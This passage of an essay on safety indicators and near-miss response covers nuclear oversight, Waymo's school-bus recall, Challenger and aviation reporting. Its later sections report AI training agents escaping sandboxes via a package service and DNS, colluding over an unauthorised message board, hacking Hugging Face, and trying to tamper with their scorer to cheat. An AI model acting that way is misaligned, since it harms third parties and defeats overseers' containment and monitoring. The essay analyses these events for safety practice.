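OpenAI also lets working teams stop an activity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity themselves if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Decisions about releasing a model are made at a higher level. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

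### The nuclear action matrix

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets most of its responses in advance so nobody has to negotiate them after a bad result. Its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, gives each performance indicator and inspection finding a colour. For unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, up to 3 is green, more than 3 is white, more than 6 is yellow and more than 25 is red.

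Where the NRC can calculate the risk, the colour of an inspection finding depends on how much the operator's failing added to the yearly probability of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000 is green, up to 1 in 100,000 is white, up to 1 in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. In the earlier invented example, the wiring fault that disabled a plant's generators for three months added about 1 in 5,000, so the finding would be red if the operator should have prevented the fault. If the fault had lasted one day, it would have added 1 in 460,000, and the finding would be white.

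The *action matrix* then turns the colours into a response. In simplified form:

| Results at the plant | Response |
|---|---|
| All green | Routine inspections; the operator corrects its own problems |
| One or two white | The operator finds the cause, and the NRC inspects its work |
| Three white in one area of safety, or one yellow | A larger inspection, which also looks for the same cause elsewhere in the plant |
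| One red, several yellow, or a long-lasting problem | A team inspects the whole plant, and the NRC may issue orders |
| Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

More senior NRC officials become involved at each step. Staff can depart from the matrix, but they need high-level approval.

The matrix does not cover every serious event. The 2020 storm at Duane Arnold scored 8 in 10,000, higher than the wiring fault, but inspectors found no significant failing by the operator, and one shutdown would not have turned the indicator white. The NRC therefore has a separate procedure for sending inspectors after a serious event, whether or not the operator was at fault.

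An AI developer could write a similar table. The coding agent's company might restrict operation if one SPI is violated, and halt all sessions if the permissions and detection SPIs are both violated, because little except the agent's own behaviour would then prevent a loss.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and stay stopped until it turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove on too early.

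*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains the cause. The cars had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove past the bus.

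The first known event was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers noticed a rising rate and found the cause in October. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November, 56 days after the first known event. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The behaviour appeared only with the new release, so returning to the previous one might have been faster, but it would also have undone the new release's improvements.

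The school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD) complained that five violations happened after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a Waymo car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. On 24 November, a regulator emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By then the district had documented 19 incidents.

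Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed that the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its Safety Board had decided on a recall on 2 December. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they operated.

The five violations were weak evidence against the fix, since Waymo was still installing it for much of that month. But with a pause during school hours, the company would have lost only a few hours of service a day, in the places where the danger was greatest. Waymo could not yet know much about whether the fix worked, so the pause seems to have been the better choice.

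The 12 citations fell within about 50 days, or roughly one every four days. If the fix had changed nothing, the chance of two weeks without a citation would have been about 4 per cent. Two clean weeks would therefore have suggested that the fix did something, but showing that it had removed nine-tenths of the problem would have taken about four months without a citation, not counting school holidays.

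The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin district had documented 23 by late January, some of them after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a violation on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus, as did five human drivers.

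The earlier correction could not have prevented this, because the car had not been trying to get out of the bus's way. When a violation recurs, the fix may have failed, or something else may have caused the same event. To tell which, a company needs one SPI for cars that pass stopped school buses and another for the cause it tried to remove. If only the second improves, the company has fixed that cause, but its cars are still dangerous because they pass stopped buses for other reasons.

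On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its earlier evaluation in favour of this one and that the total number of incidents is not public. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026.

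Most of the incidents may have come after the installation because that period was longer, not because the cars got worse. The first known event came only eight weeks before the installation ended, and the query came nearly a year after. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by three-quarters. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is good evidence of improvement if police and schools still report violations as readily as before. But the incidents after November 2025 show that the claim "the car stays stopped for school buses" was still false when Waymo called the fix sufficient.

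### OpenAI's second pause

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. It then reviewed each type of work separately before letting that work resume, and gave priority to safety research.

On 20 September, an agent in training got around the new restrictions. It was working on a search task without internet access, but it could use a DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

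The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The alert came well within the August target of 30 minutes, but the response took about five times the 30 minutes that the rules allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

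OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It used the time to look for the cause and block the route in two independent layers, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before resuming, it also had to test the repaired system with simulated attacks. OpenAI abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one.

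As with the school buses, the same kind of event happened again by a different route. In July, agents reached the internet through an internal service for software packages. In August, OpenAI said it had designed its new controls so that one compromised service would not be enough to give a model internet access. It had only begun to introduce some of those controls, and in September a single gap in the DNS filtering let a model reach the internet.

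OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping jobs. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the remaining delay, which arises because those computers briefly store the result of each permission check.

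The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. If detection and acknowledgement had taken as long as they did on 20 September, and the decision had been immediate, the whole process would have taken up to 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. Detection accounts for almost all of those 19 minutes, so a faster halt would now save little time. OpenAI also stops a job automatically when its monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, so the halt doesn't have to wait for a person.

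### Revising the safety case

Once the immediate danger is under control, engineers have to correct the safety case, starting with the claim that turned out to be false. A simplified, invented case for school buses might look like this:

- Claim: the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its signals.
  - Claim: the car recognises the signals.
  - Claim: it does not drive on to make way for the bus.
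  - Claim: remote assistants answer its questions correctly.

The events of autumn 2025 would refute the claim about making way, and therefore the top claim. Engineers then have to look for other claims that depend on the same evidence. The feature that caused the trouble was old and had worked until another part of the software changed. Tests from before that change are therefore doubtful evidence for other claims, such as those about how the car behaves around ambulances.

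Next, engineers correct the system, its operation or the argument. For example, the car whose reaction time rose to 0.9 seconds needs 26.3 metres to stop from 50 km/h but has only 25. Engineers could make the computer faster or limit the car to 45 km/h, at which it stops in 22.4 metres. If new measurements show that the car reliably detects pedestrians at 30 metres, they could keep the speed at 50 km/h and change the argument.

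Changing the argument takes the least work of the options, but it is also the easiest to misuse, because a team under pressure can relax a threshold until the violation disappears. Someone who is not responsible for the release date should therefore approve the change, and the new evidence should be strong enough that it would have justified the looser threshold from the start.

Finally, the engineers add the indicator that was missing. After the January event, this would be the error rate of remote assistants. If cars ask for help at 1 school bus in 20, and assistants wrongly answer "No" 1 time in 100, the cars will pass 1 bus in 2,000 for this reason alone. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require an error rate of at most 1 in 500. The company could measure the error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' work.

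### The cost of stopping too often

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that its new security requirements caused great cost and delays to research. Every false alarm that stops a job adds to the cost and delays.

A company can compare the cost of halting a session with the loss that halting it is likely to prevent. Suppose a coding agent's monitor flags 200 sessions a week, and 19 of them contain a real attempt to change something outside the task. If 1 session in 100 has overly broad write access, and attempts are no more common in those sessions, about 1 flagged session in 1,000 would cause a loss if nobody halted it. At $100,000 per loss, halting a flagged session prevents about $95 of damage on average. If each halt costs $50 of an engineer's time, the company should halt every flagged session.

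If the monitor instead flagged 1,000 sessions a week to find the same 19 attempts, each halt would prevent only $19 of damage on average. The company should then halt only the flagged sessions with wide access, where each halt would still prevent about $1,900, and review the others while they run. This calculation is less useful for a loss that nobody can price, such as a death or a break-in at a hospital.

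Stopping can also be dangerous. Robotaxis that stopped in the street have blocked emergency crews, and a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Grounding a fleet puts its passengers into other cars, which may be more dangerous. The robotaxi company whose test for close passes gives a false alarm every three months would lose 12 days of service a year if it grounded the fleet for three days each time. It could instead lower its cars' speed limit while engineers check the alarm, and ground the fleet only if they confirm the alarm or cannot rule it out by a preset deadline.

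## Why warnings are seen and not acted on

People often see a precursor, and sometimes investigate it, then carry on as before. They can take a near miss as a warning that a loss almost happened or as reassurance that it didn't.

### Near misses judged as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested which lesson people take. Students and NASA staff read about Chris, a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Under time pressure, Chris skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings:

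- The mission went well.
- The flaw caused a problem after launch, and the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was in the wrong position, and the craft was lost.

Only luck separates the near miss from the failure, so someone judging Chris's decisions should rate them the same in both cases. Instead, participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

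In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover or wait. The forecast gave a 95 per cent chance of a severe storm, and driving through one had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

Both groups still put the risk at 40 per cent when asked, but the near-miss group felt safer about it. Some difference between the groups could be reasonable, because earlier survivals are evidence. If the 40 per cent had come from 4 failures in 10 storms, three more storms without damage would lower the estimate to 4 in 13, or 31 per cent. But the near-miss group had not lowered its estimate, so Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk from calculated risk. If they are right, giving staff an accurate probability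 may not be enough to change what they do.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruise holidays and deep-water drilling.

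These were mostly hypothetical choices, and real behaviour is less consistent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina after people there had prepared for it, and Fran threatened the coast later that summer. The researchers found no sign that the false alarm over Bertha made people less willing to evacuate for Fran.

### Challenger

An organisation can also come to accept a warning sign gradually, over many decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book studies the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

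The designers had assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan found that this sequence recurred for years. Engineers formally acknowledged a sign of danger, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return seemed to confirm the decision, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight.

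After one space shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. NASA called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong. In a safety case, the original claim would have been that hot gas never damages the rings, with a threshold of zero. When a flight violated that claim, the engineers adopted a weaker one that the same flight satisfied.

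In 1985, after worse damage to another joint, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches. A manager waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

Vaughan argues that NASA managers largely followed the safety rules before the Challenger accident, and that each step looked reasonable to the people who took it. In the popular account, managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. If Vaughan is right, another review would not necessarily have helped, because NASA accepted the O-ring damage in its reviews.

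On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. One of the engineers later testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, which reversed the normal practice of requiring the people who want to launch to show that it is safe.

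The flight records contained a stronger warning than the one the engineers presented, because the discussion of temperature concentrated on flights with damaged rings and left out the undamaged ones. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights, 7 of which had damage in the relevant joints. All 4 of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights having damage would be about 1 in 250.

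### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, collided with an army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The jet's approach path crossed a helicopter route. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass only 75 feet below a landing plane. When investigators tested similar helicopters, the altimeters read 80 to 130 feet too low, an error larger than that gap. The TCAS collision-warning device could not make up for this because it gives no instructions to climb or descend so close to the ground.

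In March 2025, the NTSB published a count of earlier close approaches between helicopters and commercial planes at the airport. It covered October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial flights:

| Distance between the aircraft | Events | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | About 13 a day |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | About 2 a month |

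The NTSB also found that, from 2011 to 2024, at least one plane a month near the airport received a TCAS instruction to avoid a helicopter.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control and sets the helicopter routes, had the data on these events. Controllers at the airport had also proposed changes to the routes, but the FAA did not adopt them.

None of the 85 closest approaches ended in a collision, but this was weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision could still have been as high as about 3/85, or 3.5 per cent, per event (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). At 26 such events a year, that would mean almost one collision a year.

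In January 2026, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the collision included the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to an approach path, and its failure to regularly review the routes and available data or to act on recommendations. The NTSB also cited the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew's failure to do so that night. It listed poor sharing and analysis of data between the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations as a contributing factor.

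The count of close approaches had no threshold and wasn't tied to a safety claim. If the FAA had claimed that helicopters and landing planes stay at least 1,500 feet apart horizontally or 200 feet apart vertically, and had allowed one exception a year, the count would probably have exceeded that limit within the first month or two. Someone would then have had to explain why the route was still open.

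### The Hugging Face intrusion

The people who saw warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had much less time to act than the FAA did. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion, published that August, includes a table of events timed to the minute.

In May and June, OpenAI was training new research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training tasks, agents had no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. Some tasks required a file that the agent could not reach. On 12 May, an agent left a note in a shared internal service for software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as an unauthorised message board.

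By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access, but the training continued.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models can find and exploit software weaknesses. They found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

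On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. An alert the next day led responders to discover that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known route to administrator access. A rebuilt version was running within five and a half hours of the security incident being opened. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although the on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

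Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI did not notice at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later. They connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it on 21 July, although California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped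 Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's own systems.

### The claims that had failed

The table below is an analysis, not OpenAI's own account. The break-in on 11 July is treated as the loss event, and the claims are inferred from what OpenAI says its controls were meant to do.

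| Warning | Who saw it | Decision | Lead time | Containment claim it contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: disallowed internet access | An internal team | Training continued | 46 days | Agents without permission cannot reach the internet |
| 27 June: suspicious activity in the research network | On-call responders | The evaluation continued | 14 days | Agents in an evaluation cannot reach the rest of the network |
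| 5 July: package service under unauthorised control | Incident responders | Partial fixes, and testing resumed on 7 July | 6 days | Agents cannot take over the services that help to contain them |

Each claim needed a threshold of zero, so a single event was enough to refute it. The claims also mattered more than usual because the safety of the test depended mostly on containment. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure everything the models could do, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover these tests.

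OpenAI had enough time to stop the evaluation after any of the three warnings. The shortest lead time was six days, and on 19 July OpenAI took only hours to begin stopping it. But stopping the evaluation would have helped only if staff had kept it stopped until they understood how the agents were getting out. On 5 July, staff closed the known route to administrator access, but the agents got out again by exploiting a flaw that OpenAI did not know about.

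When the May warning came, OpenAI could still have interrupted the training of the model that drove the intrusion. That model was trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that some agents had received rewards for tampering with their surroundings, which can reinforce the habit. In July, repairing the package service removed the message board but did not reduce the model's tendency to build another.

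### Why people let the tests continue

OpenAI has not published its staff's reasoning for these decisions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for leaving it out. He writes that on several occasions, including in late May, a team saw the message board and decided not to intervene or tell its superiors. That goes further than OpenAI's account, which records a decision on 27 June not to stop the evaluation but describes none in May.

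Near-miss bias is a plausible explanation, because agents had been breaking out for a month without any known harm when the on-call staff dealt with the June alert. The evaluation may also have made the alert look normal. Its purpose was to have agents attack software, so an attack on the wrong software could easily have seemed like part of the test.

How OpenAI classified the events probably mattered too. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security problem. A security team that finds a compromised service will naturally repair and restore it, as OpenAI's did on 5 July. A team that studied model behaviour might have asked why agents with separate tasks were writing to one another. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and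 security incidents.

Some of the evidence was in records that nobody had analysed. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents improperly sharing data, rose sharply. An indicator that counted every case equally would not have shown this change. Mowshowitz argues that these trends were "not that hidden", which may be true of the records, but OpenAI measured the trends only after the intrusion.

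### Why the agents attacked

Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour independently. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July.

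About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours of the new board's first message, agents had found a way to get the answer to any task in the evaluation without solving it. They then worried that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks or credentials the group could share.

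The agents were mistaken about the scorer. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the answer. Many agents already had what they needed for a full score but kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their results.

OpenAI also found that impossible tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. A developer can count the apparently impossible tasks before a test begins, so their number could be a useful leading indicator.

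Some agents refused to take part. One wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not join. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A developer therefore cannot rely on an agent's reluctance as a barrier if other agents can persuade it to proceed.

Greenblatt and the other investigators, who were not paid, agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its investigation. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of who saw each warning and what they decided relies on OpenAI's own statements.

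### Replaying the intrusion

In August, OpenAI said the monitoring it had deployed by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later replay, it found that its improved monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and over 30 hours before they compromised Hugging Face.

Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a test. During the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the run within three hours even though the automatic shutdown failed.

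But the alert in the replay would have come in about the second week of July, roughly six weeks after a team at OpenAI first saw disallowed internet access. OpenAI's new monitor would have helped only if people had responded to its alert differently than they did to the earlier warnings in May and June. The monitor may therefore matter less than OpenAI's August rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

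The replay also tested the monitor on a case that OpenAI had studied closely. OpenAI had used what it learned from the intrusion to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour for its review of past training and evaluations. If the monitor in the replay benefited from that work, its success is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar failure. Replaying one incident cannot measure the false-alarm rate either. A monitor that raised an alert for every session would pass the same test, but staff would soon ignore it.

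The September escape was a better test because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. The monitor's quick alert that day is good evidence that it detects new cases of agents reaching the internet. The alert is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had been watching for this kind since July.

### Allowing for hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in 1975. OpenAI seems undecided about how clear its warnings were. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

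Judging the decision of 27 June fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Suppose the on-call staff had handled 200 alerts from hacking evaluations, and only this one came before a loss. Someone who let every test continue would have been right 199 times, and each time would have made the next alert look less serious. OpenAI's technical report gives no such figure. For Washington, the NTSB's count at least includes the close approaches that ended safely.

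A company could test its responders' judgement by showing records of old alerts, including some that led to nothing, to people who do not know what happened next. If most of them would have stopped the evaluation on 27 June and let the harmless ones run, the warning was clear at the time. If they would have stopped all of them or none, the warning seems clear mostly because of hindsight.

Evidence from before July also showed that an intrusion like this was possible. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, writes that the research group Epoch AI had come to expect, from expert assessments and tests of hacking ability, that leading models could carry out such an attack. The Stack quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke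 out*, reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the intrusion that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The on-call staff could not have known from any of this that agents were about to attack Hugging Face, but it makes it harder to defend the view that a breach of containment in a hacking test was a minor matter.

The case for stopping on 27 June also holds if nobody could have predicted the break-in. The responders had found agents using an unauthorised message board and moving through a network they were supposed to be isolated from, so the claim that the agents were contained was already false. Pausing one evaluation would have wasted some computing time and delayed some results, which seems worthwhile to find out why containment had failed.

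### Deciding in advance

One remedy is to decide in advance which observations require a response. OpenAI is writing a list of escalation triggers, graded by severity, that includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security. It is also defining which teams must take part and who may pause or restart the work. All three warnings before the intrusion would have met at least one of these triggers, which is unsurprising because OpenAI drew up the list afterwards.

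A more general trigger would be any observation that contradicts a containment claim. It would cover routes that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on how the agents broke the claim. Anyone who wants to resume should then have to show that the claim is true again. On 7 July, OpenAI could have shown that it had closed one route out, but not that the agents were contained, because nobody had yet worked out why they kept trying to leave.

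Tinsley and colleagues' experiments suggest that the wording of an incident report can also help. A report could say "Agents reached the internet, and we found no harm" or "Agents reached the internet, and none of our controls would have stopped them from attacking another company." Both could have been accurate in late May, but the second describes a disaster that almost happened rather than one that did not occur, so a manager who read it would probably have been more likely to stop the training.

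## Reporting near misses outside the organisation

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, narrowly missed a mountain after a misunderstanding with air traffic control. The pilots told their company. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) recounts that the airlines had no way to share such warnings with one another. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, United had also told the FAA, which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

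### Why one company's records are not enough

United could not easily tell from a single event whether the crew or the procedure was at fault. Suppose a confusing procedure causes a near miss once in every 500,000 flights. An airline with 100,000 flights a year has less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least two in a year. If ten such airlines pool their reports, the chance rises to 59 per cent. Two similar reports from different airlines make it much more likely that the procedure is at fault.

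AI developers have far more activity to search, but serious events are rare for them too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by an AI model, which found four cases in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Another developer that used the same partner could have had the same fault without knowing it.

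Anthropic reported the first three cases on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. OpenAI's announcement probably prompted some of the searches that found them.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

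After the TWA crash, the FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, the programme received no reports in six months. The pilots' union said that reports could not go to the FAA, presumably because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, therefore took over and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

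NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, cabin crew member or other aviation worker describes an unsafe event or condition. A strip at the top of the form holds the person's name and address.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how to handle it. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
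3. If the report describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that is able to fix it.
4. Analysts choose some reports for closer study, and may telephone the reporter with questions. They combine reports of the same event into one record.
5. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes all identifying details and destroys the original report.
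6. The anonymous record goes into a public database.

The returned strip can protect a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA may still find a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have filed the report within 10 days, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years. A separate regulation, quoted in NASA (2016), bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. The protection therefore covers honest mistakes that did not end in an accident, which are the events safety analysts most need people to report.

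From 2014 to 2023, NASA sent 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. A quarter of them concerned the condition of airports. One alert in 2023 led the FAA to discover that a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA said it would correct the charts. NASA has no power to order a correction, so the system depends on the recipients to act. Before the 2025 collision, the FAA had data on thousands of close approaches near Washington but did not move the helicopter route.

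ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. Monthly reports have risen from about 400 in its early days to about 8,800, but this does not mean that flying has become 22 times as dangerous. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and rose by 62 per cent over the next three years.

These counts are not rates, because nobody knows what share of unsafe events people report. Pilots may be more likely to file when they think someone else has noticed their mistake and they want the protection. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* suggests that programmes which monitor flight data may also affect how crews use the system, and advises caution with any statistics based only on report counts. ASRS is good at revealing that a hazard exists, but a safety performance indicator needs data with a known exposure.

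### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Companies can only pool reports of AI incidents if they agree on what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and uses a definition that includes both harmful events and near misses.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This makes it closer to a near miss or a precursor than to what safety engineers call a hazard, such as the hot oil in the pan. The OECD runs a public monitor of both kinds of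 event. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) explains the monitor's label for Anthropic's summer break-ins by noting that a malfunction directly caused the unauthorised access.

The US national standards institute and two security agencies drew a different line between incidents and near misses in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) uses the US government's preferred term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" (SI). It defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near miss stops short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

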